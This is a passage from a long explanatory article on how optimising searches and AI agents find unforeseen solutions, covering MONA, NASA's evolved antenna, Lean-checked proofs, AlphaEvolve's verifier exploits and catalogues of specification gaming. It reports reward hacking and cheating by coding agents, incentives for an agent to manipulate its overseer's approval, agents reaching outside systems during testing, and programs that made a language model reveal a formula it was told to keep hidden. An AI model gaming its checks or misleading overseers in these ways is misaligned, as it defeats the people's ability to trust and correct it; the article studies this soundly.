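The overseer's forecasts can also be inaccurate. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, a range of settings still produced the intended behaviour, though the agent needed credit for more than one move. Lindner gave a range of roughly five to 15 moves as an example. He considered random errors fairly harmless because they are unlikely to favour the steps that prepare an exploit. A consistent bias towards those steps would be worse, and he regarded it as an open question whether human overseers have one.

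Heath tested approval that a program had learned from examples. One simple classifier predicted whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to the exploit, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. In the best run the agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit anything, so the result does not show that learned approval is safe.

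### Exploits that remain

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the coding experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Flattery by chatbots is another example. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of single responses, and a flattering response can earn a high rating immediately. Lindner considers this kind of training close to MONA already. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a step look better than it is.

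The method's developers argue that single-step exploits are easier to detect than multi-step ones and usually do less damage. Within one step, an agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and cannot first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation. The argument depends on the designer choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge. They admit that for a strongly superhuman agent, the steps might have to be very short, and that nobody knows how short.

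Multi-step exploits can also survive by accident. Filan pointed out that a loan summary might vary slightly with nationality even if training had never encouraged this. The agent could then learn to use that variation in the second step, where it is rewarded for a correct decision. Lindner thought this might well happen with stronger training. Filan also asked why training with MONA had not produced trivial tests, since the rater's instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Lindner replied that the rater probably preferred more varied tests anyway, as a person would, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

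In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might have acquired goals that differ from its reward, and could then choose a step that commits its later self to pursuing them, even though training gave it no incentive to do so. If the overseer's approval really is independent of outcomes, a designer who uses MONA can know in advance that training will not reward a step for consequences the overseer failed to forecast. The designer can therefore foresee this property of the training process, but that does not guarantee that the finished agent will take only steps an overseer would approve.

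### The cost in performance

Farquhar and colleagues write that agents trained with MONA avoid harmful plans that people cannot understand, but "they will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good." The authors add that such an agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee thought hard about the move and commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it. Strong players might therefore have given it some approval. Filan thought some new opening moves found by Go programs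 were better examples, because people often understand them only after looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program using a good amateur's judgement as the approval, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

The agent can do better than its overseer because judging a proposal is easier than inventing one. Lindner said that he often recognises a student's research idea as excellent although he would not have thought of it himself. Farquhar and colleagues prove a more limited claim, that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward that the expert could expect to earn by continuing from there. MONA therefore favours steps whose value the overseer can recognise when the agent proposes them, even if the overseer could not have worked out the plan beforehand.

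Designers can usually recover some performance by crediting each step with the rewards from a few later steps, though this risks more exploits. The paper includes an example in which counting more rewards makes the agent do worse. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path, which is worth 91 in total. An agent that counts two rewards compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, worth −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path again. Because of cases like this, the paper has no proof of a general rule for how performance changes with the number of rewards counted.

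In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and patch exploits before they did catastrophic harm. One co-author, replying to a comment on the post, added that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. METR's measurements later that year showed that this was no longer true, although they covered only cheating that METR could detect. Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since an agent trained with MONA will often look worse on the scores they use to judge it. In the coding experiment, only the researchers' held-out tests showed that MONA's programs were better.

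## Accepting unforeseen designs after a check

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies whose value its overseer cannot recognise. A designer who wants those strategies can let the search return anything in its search space and then test the finished result with a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects it. The test suites that GenProg and the coding agents exploited were weak checkers. NASA engineers checked an evolved antenna by physical measurement, and mathematicians use a small program to check proofs that machines have found.

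### An antenna for three small satellites

The three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5), each about half a metre across, measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each had one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who evolved antennas for the mission, report that each antenna originally had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide. Its gain had to be at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40° and 80° from its axis. A gain of 0 decibels means that the signal in that direction is as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

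The requirements also limited how much of the signal could bounce back from the antenna instead of leaving it. Engineers express this as a voltage standing wave ratio, *s*, where

reflected share of the power = ((*s* − 1) / (*s* + 1))²

The ratio had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency, so less than 0.8% and 4% of the power, respectively, could bounce back.

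These requirements leave the shape of the wire open. The team represented each candidate as a short set of instructions for building it. One instruction adds a straight piece of wire, and others turn the direction of the next piece. For example, "forward 2 cm, turn 60°, forward 1 cm" makes a wire with one bend. The first version of the algorithm evolved a single arm, and the software placed four copies of it around the axis. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the algorithm tried to minimise

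score = reflection term × gain error × count of directions below the minimum gain

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that NASA also ran a second evolutionary algorithm, with a different representation and score, and built the best antenna from each. SpaceNews reports that the first design took about ten hours of computing, and quotes Jason Lohn, a team member: "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have".

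### A new orbit and a second search

While the first antenna was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40° of its axis, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength. No antenna with four identical arms could meet this requirement, because the signals from the arms cancel out along the axis. The team could therefore rule out every such design, including those it had never simulated.

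The second search used a single arm. The team also excluded branching wires, which had proved hard to make precisely enough. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the antenna needed an even signal all the way round, and the team replaced the last term of the score with a measure of unevenness. It also changed the gain error. For a gain *g*, a target *T* and a minimum *m*, the penalty in each direction was

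0, if *g* ≥ *T*

*T* − *g*, if *m* ≤ *g* < *T*

(*T* − *m*) + 3 × (*m* − *g*), if *g* < *m*

At most angles the target was 2 decibels and the minimum was 0. The penalty was therefore 1 point for a gain of 1 decibel and 5 points for a gain of −1 decibel. Between 40° and 80° the target was 2 decibels higher than the mission required, which left some margin in case the real antenna performed worse than the simulated one.

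The result was a single wire with several sharp bends at odd angles. Linden and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to design such a shape. Changing the software and evolving the new antenna took less than a month. The team tested the antenna at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. The mission launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved design among its antennas. According to Linden and colleagues, the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

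A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, a helix of four wires. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of these helices had an efficiency of 38%, one helix paired with one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. However, the patterns the team published for the mixed pair were measured with a different evolved antenna from the one it says flew.

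The chamber test covered the properties named in the requirements. Linden and colleagues only supposed that the antenna might be more reliable, because it had fewer parts. A test also could not show that the requirements were the right ones. The first evolved antenna met all its original requirements but would have been unsuitable for the new orbit.

The simulator scored every candidate during the search, so the search could have exploited a fault in it, as Sims's swimmers did. The chamber test came later, and the team needed it for only a few antennas. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad candidate in a thousand, at random. If a team submits two bad candidates, the chance of a wrong pass is 0.2%. If a search submits 5,000, the chance of at least one is

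1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If a check wrongly passes a bad candidate, a search that keeps whatever passes will keep that candidate. A test applied only to a few finalists is harder to exploit than an equally accurate test that scores every candidate, because it gives the search fewer chances to find an error in the test.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or programs write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Other parts help the user write a proof and turn it into a form the kernel can read.

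Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. Suppose *h* is a proof of the statement *P*, and *f* is a proof that *P* implies *Q*. In Lean, *f* is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*, so applying *f* to *h* gives a proof of *Q*. The kernel checks that *f* takes a proof of *P* and that *h* is one. If *h* proved a different statement, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the step. The kernel checks every step of a proof, however long, by a few fixed rules.

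In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the aim of a proof search for a statement *T* is to find a proof π such that

Verifier(π, *T*) = 1

The condition does not depend on whether a mathematician wrote the proof π or a program found it after millions of bad guesses. The software that helps to write proofs can have many faults, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof. The user only has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on.

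### AlphaProof at the Mathematical Olympiad

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers created training material by automatically translating 80 million statements into Lean. AlphaProof then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. Lean could check every attempt, so people didn't have to mark them.

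AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the developers as saying that this took "several days of computation", whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

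Before the contest, the developers could not know which problems AlphaProof would solve or what arguments it would use, but they could know that any proof the kernel accepted would be a valid proof of the Lean statement. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the result also depended on their translations.

Mistranslation matters less in training than in the contest. If software turns a textbook problem into a slightly different one, a proof of the new statement is still useful practice. The error does harm when somebody relies on the theorem because they think it matches the textbook problem.

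### What a checked proof leaves open

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the kernel cannot tell whether a formal statement matches the conjecture in a paper's title. A person has to compare the two, and a mistake at this stage produces no error message. Fermat's last theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If the translator forgets to require positive numbers, a search can return a perfectly valid disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. This would be an unforeseen maximum, like the 23-metre lens.

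A translator can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a theorem assumes that a number is both smaller than 2 and larger than 3, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will correctly accept a short proof even though no number satisfies the assumption.

A Lean file can also contain added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or "sorry", a placeholder for a missing argument that later results can build on. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, relies on three standard axioms. A Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can check for additions without studying the proof. Some proof commands also leave part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so the reader has to trust more software.

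The kernel could contain a flaw, and a search rewarded when the kernel accepts its proofs might find it. A designer can test for this by running the search on a false statement, such as 0 = 1. Failure to find a proof would be evidence that the kernel is sound, but not a guarantee. A second kernel written by other programmers can also recheck a proof, since it is unlikely to have the same flaw.

These weaknesses are easier to examine than the proof. A mathematician can read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, and ignore thousands of lines of argument. For a theorem about a physical device, they would also have to check whether the definitions describe the device accurately.

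### Numerical checks that AlphaEvolve exploited

A program can often score a mathematical object numerically even when nobody has a formal proof about it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used this approach on 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs. A verifier supplied by the user scores each program's output, and the best programs go into the next round. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems, equalled it on 36, and fell short on the rest.

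The team also saw what it calls a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem it attempted, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that maximised a certain ratio of integrals. A computer usually estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve found highly irregular functions for which these estimates were badly wrong. The team could tell that the scores were impossible because mathematicians had already proved that the ratio could not exceed 0.411. On a problem with no proven limit, researchers could mistake a false score for a discovery.

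Georgiev and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, but they say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant over each of a fixed number of intervals. A computer can integrate these without guessing what happens between sample points. The search can still produce surprising solutions under this restriction. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve improved a bound with a very irregular function of 50,000 steps.

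Another problem asks whether every convex polygon has a corner that is not equally far from four other corners. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Tao (2025) writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that the first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed only slightly. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the verifier counted their distances as equal. The team's published method divides each corner's error by the square of the shortest side, so making that side ten times shorter multiplies the penalty for the same error by 100. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner is equally far from three others, but never from four.

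The clearest repair concerned graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The aim was to find how few triangles a large graph can have for each edge density, the share of all possible edges that it contains. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs. The verifier plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. But the true minimum is a curve that bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it. AlphaEvolve chose graphs whose lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its score was better than the true optimum.

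For example, a graph with an edge density of 1/2 can be triangle-free, while one with an edge density of 2/3 must have a triangle density of at least 2/9, or about 0.222. Halfway between, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line joining these two points gives a triangle density of 0.111, but no graph achieves this because the true minimum is about 0.119.

The team replaced the straight lines with an upper bound it could prove. The minimum never falls as edges are added, and it rises at a slope of at most 3. The new verifier therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each proposed graph and a line of slope 3 to the right. At 7/12, the left-hand graph gives a bound of 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and the right-hand graph gives 0.222. The verifier uses the lower bound, 0.222. This is far above the true minimum of 0.119, but the verifier's bound can never be below the true minimum. AlphaEvolve could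 now improve its score only by finding graphs closer to the true curve, and it converged on the correct solution.

The team used the same principle for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass round a corner in a corridor. A verifier that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments might accept one that cuts through a wall between those moments, so the team counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. The team estimates that the true volume is 1.84, about 0.03 more than it could prove with this method.

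A search can also exploit rounding errors, because computers normally round numbers to about 16 significant digits. Exact arithmetic prevents this. For one problem, the team wrote a fast verifier with ordinary arithmetic and a slower one that used exact fractions. Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range that must contain the true value. He adds that designing a verifier that AlphaEvolve cannot exploit takes considerable human effort.

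Some numerical answers lead to full proofs. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The calculated positions could contain tiny errors, but the team could prove that if the errors are small enough, the positions can be adjusted into an exact solution.

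Strict arithmetic does not help if the verifier tests too few cases. On a tiling problem from the 2025 Olympiad, the team asked for a program that worked on square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 9 or 16. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave the best tiling for those sizes, but the program whose results the team plotted was unreliable at other sizes.

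In one experiment with AlphaEvolve, the easiest part of the verifier to exploit was a language model. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model was told not to reveal it, but some questions made it repeat the formula, and the best programs quickly asked such questions. The team then had the system convert every answer to "yes" or "no". This stopped the model from repeating the formula, although it still gave many wrong answers.

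### From a numerical pattern to a Lean proof

Georgiev and colleagues took one result from a numerical search to a formal proof. The finite field Kakeya problem is to find the size of the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general way to build small sets of this kind in three dimensions. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote an ordinary proof of their size, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean.

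The same method failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced area of mathematics, and AlphaProof could not formalise it. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof themselves. Lean can check a proof only after a person or program has written it out in full, and writing it out is much harder when mathlib lacks the necessary results.

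### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the project's repository, reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors.

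The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a mistaken sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistake, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. A kernel is well suited to catching a wrong sign, because the steps that depend on the sign no longer follow.

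Independent checking has been patchy. In late November, Infobae described individual experts finding errors and reading particular papers, but no systematic review of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The manuscripts also vary in readability. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the one on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof can show that a result is correct even if no mathematician understands the argument.

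Lean proofs also provide no evidence about how the model produced them, because the kernel would accept the same proof whether OpenAI had needed one attempt or a thousand. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every manuscript from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

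Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because they were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, there may be no earlier conjecture to compare with the formal statement. A reader can still learn exactly what the model proved, but has to decide whether the statement is interesting.

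### What acceptance establishes

A checker is sound for a property if it accepts only candidates that have that property. With a sound checker, the designer can foresee that every accepted solution will have the property, however powerful the search becomes. With an unsound checker, a more powerful search is more likely to find the candidates that the checker wrongly accepts.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that this approach works only in fields with reliable evaluators. Antenna engineers can state and measure most of what they want from an antenna, and mathematicians can often state a theorem exactly. Tests for software repairs like GenProg's cover only some of the properties that matter.

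The check also has to come before the candidate can do harm. An antenna in a test chamber or a proof in a text file can safely be left there until it is checked. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems did so during testing, so checking only their finished work would have been too late.

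## What the catalogues show and how the cases compare

Thompson's circuit, the evolved radio and GenProg's empty lists all appear in catalogues of surprising results from optimising searches. Writers on AI safety often cite these catalogues as evidence that searches produce results their designers did not expect. The catalogues are good evidence of how this happens, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

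### Three catalogues

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection, in four categories: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, searches that exposed bugs, solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resembled living things. Some anecdotes share a heading, but counting each experiment separately gives eight in every category.

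Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a narrower list, which includes only specification gaming and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The list began in April 2018 with 30 examples, and a copy stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62. Anyone can propose new ones through an online form. The spreadsheet's eight columns describe each example and identify its authors, its original source, and the person or work that supplied it. No column records how many runs produced the behaviour or whether anyone managed to prevent it.

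AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) has a broader inclusion rule, which covers unexpected solutions whether they come from a badly specified goal or from successful optimisation. The list describes itself as "highly incomplete".

A system can learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, which DeepMind (2022) calls goal misgeneralisation. In training, such a system can behave identically to one that has learned the intended goal, and so earn the same reward. None of the lists above concentrates on these cases, but DeepMind collects examples in a separate public list.

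The catalogues also overlap. Of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, 17 describe experiments that Lehman and colleagues also mention, so their evidence is partly the same. The list's sources also vary in quality. Most entries cite a paper or a technical blog, but one, about a robot vacuum cleaner that had no rear bumper sensors and learned to drive backwards, cites a tweet. Another describes a genetic algorithm that classified images by inferring from timing where each file lay on the hard drive. This would be a striking example of an unlisted input, but the source is a comment on an internet forum. An entry about overpowered weapons in a video game seems to describe a networking fault, not the result of a search.

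### How often searches surprise

Nobody counted the searches that went as expected. The 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues would look the same whether they came from 900 research projects, a rate of one in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand. The collection therefore does not establish that surprise is common in digital evolution. Lehman and colleagues conclude that it is, based on the number and variety of their anecdotes. They may be right, and they suggest surveying researchers to measure how often it happens.

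Many surprises must also have gone unrecorded, because researchers usually publish the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one and fix bugs without mentioning them. With biases in both directions, the true rate could be higher or lower than the catalogues suggest.

A few anecdotes include rates within a single experiment. In one study with Avida, digital organisms in about half the populations evolved the ability to test whether two numbers were equal. Each of these populations used a different program, between 17 and 43 instructions long. Such rates indicate how reliably one search repeats a result, but they don't measure how many research projects produce surprises.

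Studies of language-model agents have improved on this by counting every run, including those without cheating. METR found that o3 cheated far more often on one collection of tasks than on another. Such a large difference within one model suggests that optimising searches have no single rate of cheating. The 2024 copy of Krakovna's list largely predates this work. Its newest dated source is from 2021, and only one entry concerns a language model, which produced obscene text after a programming error reversed the sign of its reward.

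The catalogues are more useful for showing what is possible. If the stories are true, one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a search could never exploit a loophole, and a long list makes it harder to dismiss each loophole as an isolated oversight.

### The neural network that recognised the weather

The best-known story of this kind is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It correctly sorted photographs the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance on a new set. The researchers then realised that the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because they had photographed the tanks in one kind of weather and the empty woods in the other.

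Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story and finds no original source for any of them. The versions place the events anywhere from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. In some, the network recognises the weather, and in others it recognises the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus puts the tanks in sunshine, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 retelling puts them under cloud.

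The 1992 article already calls the story a "legend". Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* uses the article's date to rule out a widely used data set as the origin. Hubert Dreyfus also told the story in a book that year, but left out the word "legend", so it read as fact.

The most likely origin of the tank story is an unanswered question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network trained to detect tanks. Fredkin had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

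Branwen connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who developed a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which may explain why no published result contradicted the rumour. The project also processed its photographs with a Laplacian, which measures how much each point differs from its neighbours. If a point has a brightness of 120 and its neighbours average 100, the difference is 20, and it remains 20 if the whole photograph is brighter by 50. A network that receives only these differences cannot sort photographs by overall brightness, although it could still use the sharper shadows of a sunny day.

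If this was the project Fredkin heard about, its developers had already removed the signal he suspected. But Branwen inferred the connection, since Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the project.

In a similar story, a network trained to distinguish wolves from dogs learned to recognise snow instead. Branwen traces it to a 2016 study in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it.

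Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates a real problem, and that if such failures were common, people could cite actual ones. The pneumonia models that recognised the hospital are an actual failure and a better example, because Zech's team confirmed the cause with a controlled test, which no version of the tank story describes.

### Where the unforeseen element entered

The four categories used by Lehman and colleagues describe how each result struck the researchers. A designer who wants to prevent surprises also needs to know which part of the set-up made them possible. The classification below, which is this reference's own, sorts the 32 anecdotes by the part that did something the designer had not allowed for. "Nowhere" means the set-up worked as intended and the search found an unexpected or better result of the kind the designer was looking for.

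| Point of entry | Anecdotes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Sims's falling creatures; Krcah's toppling poles; GenProg; the long lens; impossible rock layouts; bloated programs | 6 |
| Model of the world, including the software that ran or copied candidates | Carbon atoms; Sims's swimmers and jumpers; Cheney's robots; the aircraft brake; tic-tac-toe; NERO; Q\*bert; two robot arms; a compact program; a useless fin; doubled genomes | 12 |
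| Data or inputs | Ellefsen's alternating food; Ofria's fixed test numbers | 2 |
| Physical medium | None | 0 |
| Nowhere | A step counter; elbow walking; signalling robots; light-seeking robots; a car picture; tables and music; museum art; muscles and bones; digital parasites; the equality test; a rule about genome size; hidden genes | 12 |

Marc Schoenauer's work on rock layouts shows a typical fault in the objective. He used an evolutionary algorithm to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored the candidate layouts by a standard measure from geology. The search produced chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that had excellent scores, but an expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data would accept them.

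Bloat is a less obvious case. When researchers evolve computer programs, the programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing except protect their offspring from damage. If a program has only 10 working lines, every random change hits one of them, but if it also has 90 useless lines, only one change in ten does. Selection therefore favours programs that mutation seldom harms, although the researchers want programs that work better.

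In the software cases, candidates often exploited programs that other people had written. In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas, an evolved program played tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board and won many games by moving to an extremely distant square. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the square. Robots in the video game NERO learned to wiggle up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in a commercial game engine.

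Another search found a sequence of moves in the Atari game Q\*bert that stopped the game from advancing after the first level and let the player keep collecting points. This raised the best reported score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known of the bug, but they had worked on a different version.

In two experiments, a robot arm, simulated or real, worked around a disabled part. In one, the experimenter had deliberately disabled the gripper so that it could not grasp a box, and the search found a way to force the gripper open by striking the box. In the other, a bug had disabled the arm's main motor, and the arm turned itself by whipping its elbow round. Both count as software or world-model cases here, because the designers were wrong about what the robot could still do.

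Elbow walking belongs under "nowhere". Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to cope with injuries, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground. The search found a valid solution in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Several placements are debatable. The carbon model supplied both the physics and the score, so it could count as a faulty objective. The compact program relied on the order in which a logic engine applied its rules, the useless fin survived because mutation could never fully remove a body part, and the doubled genomes came from a detail of how Avida's organisms copied themselves. The last three did no harm, and if they count as "nowhere", that category rises to 15 and "the model of the world" falls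 to nine.

The zero for the physical medium reflects the contributors' own work, in which most evolved their candidates in simulation. Lehman and colleagues mention Thompson's circuit only as a comparison with the compact program. They also say the circuit worked only at the particular temperatures in the laboratory, which makes it sound more fragile than Thompson found.

In the 16 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues file under faulty fitness functions and bugs, the unforeseen element entered through the model of the world in nine, the objective in five and the data in two. This suggests that designers should look beyond the objective, mainly at the model of the world, since a better objective would have left most of these openings in place.

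### The seven cases compared

The table applies the same question to the seven cases. "Derivable" means derivable with feasible effort.

| Case | What the designer fixed | Where the surprise entered | Derivable? | Did a fix hold? | Cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Chip area, tones and score | Physical medium | No | Design rules would exclude it; he proposed varied test conditions instead | Rules exclude unconventional, possibly smaller circuits |
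| Evolved radio | Components, target frequency and score | Physical medium | Arguably | Untested; shielding or a higher threshold might work | A higher threshold could hinder the early search |
| Software worlds | Rules, starting conditions and score | Objective, simulator or test inputs | Often | Often, sometimes after several attempts | Usually small |
| X-ray classifiers | Images, labels and type of network | Data | Hospital signal: partly; race signal: probably not | Rebalancing worked for the hospital signal; masking weakened the race signal | Lower scores at the training hospitals; masking also weakened diagnosis |
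| Coding agents | Tasks, tests and sandbox | Tests and surrounding software | The kind, but often not the instance | Mostly; exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% in Thaman's study | Slight there; hiding tests lowered honest scores elsewhere |
| MONA | Rewards and the overseer's approval | Objective | The kind of exploit, but not always the method | Yes in three environments, if approval ignored outcomes | Good strategies the overseer cannot recognise |
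| Checked antennas and proofs | Requirements or theorem, and the check | Nowhere, or a weak numerical verifier | Usually not the solution | Provable bounds stopped the verifier exploits | Human effort and some valid solutions |

The cases differ most clearly in whether the designer wrote the world in which the search ran or used an existing one. When a creature exploited Sims's simulator or a controller exploited Feldt's, the cause was in the code, and the programmers found it. Thompson and Layzell never identified their circuit's timing mechanism, and Gichoya's team could not trace the race signal to any one part of an X-ray. A designer who cannot find a cause cannot remove it directly and can only restrict the conditions or inputs, such as the temperature, the strength of outside signals or the area of the image.

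This also affects how much of value a fix removes. Repairing a simulator removes false energy that the designer never wanted, so little is lost. In an X-ray, the same pixels carry information about both race and disease, so masking weakened diagnosis as well as race recognition. Conventional design rules for circuits similarly exclude useful physical behaviour along with the unreliable kind.

MONA is an exception to this pattern. The researchers wrote its test environments, yet the method can still reduce an agent's performance because it restricts every step the agent learns instead of repairing a particular fault.

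Many worlds are a mixture of the two. The team that ran the search on Q\*bert did not write the game and could not explain why its platforms began to blink. The designers of coding tasks write or choose the tests, but the agent also works with an operating system, version-control software and testing tools that other people wrote. The complete code for all of this may exist, but no designer has read every line. In practice, such a world is closer to Layzell's laboratory than to a small simulator, except that engineers can usually trace the cause of an exploit afterwards.

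The same division separates derivable surprises from the rest less clearly. Baker's team wrote the rules behind box surfing but did not foresee it, while the inverted shades in Mount Sinai's X-rays were easy to spot, although the researchers did not control the hospital. These judgements are also made after the event, so hindsight bias probably makes some surprises look more derivable than they were.

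The seven cases have the same selection bias as the catalogues, since each is notable for an unexpected solution or an attempt to control one. They can show how fixes differ, but not how often designers need them. Designers usually face difficulties when a search runs in a world whose rules they did not write. The antenna is an exception, because NASA's engineers could measure its gain without first explaining why each bend was there.

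## What can be proved about bounding a search

The seven cases show what particular searches returned, which is weak evidence about what another search will do. A proof can cover every candidate in a search space, including those nobody has examined, as long as its assumptions hold. Mathematicians and AI researchers have proved several results of this kind. These results do not establish that designers cannot confine a search at all, though some readers think they do.

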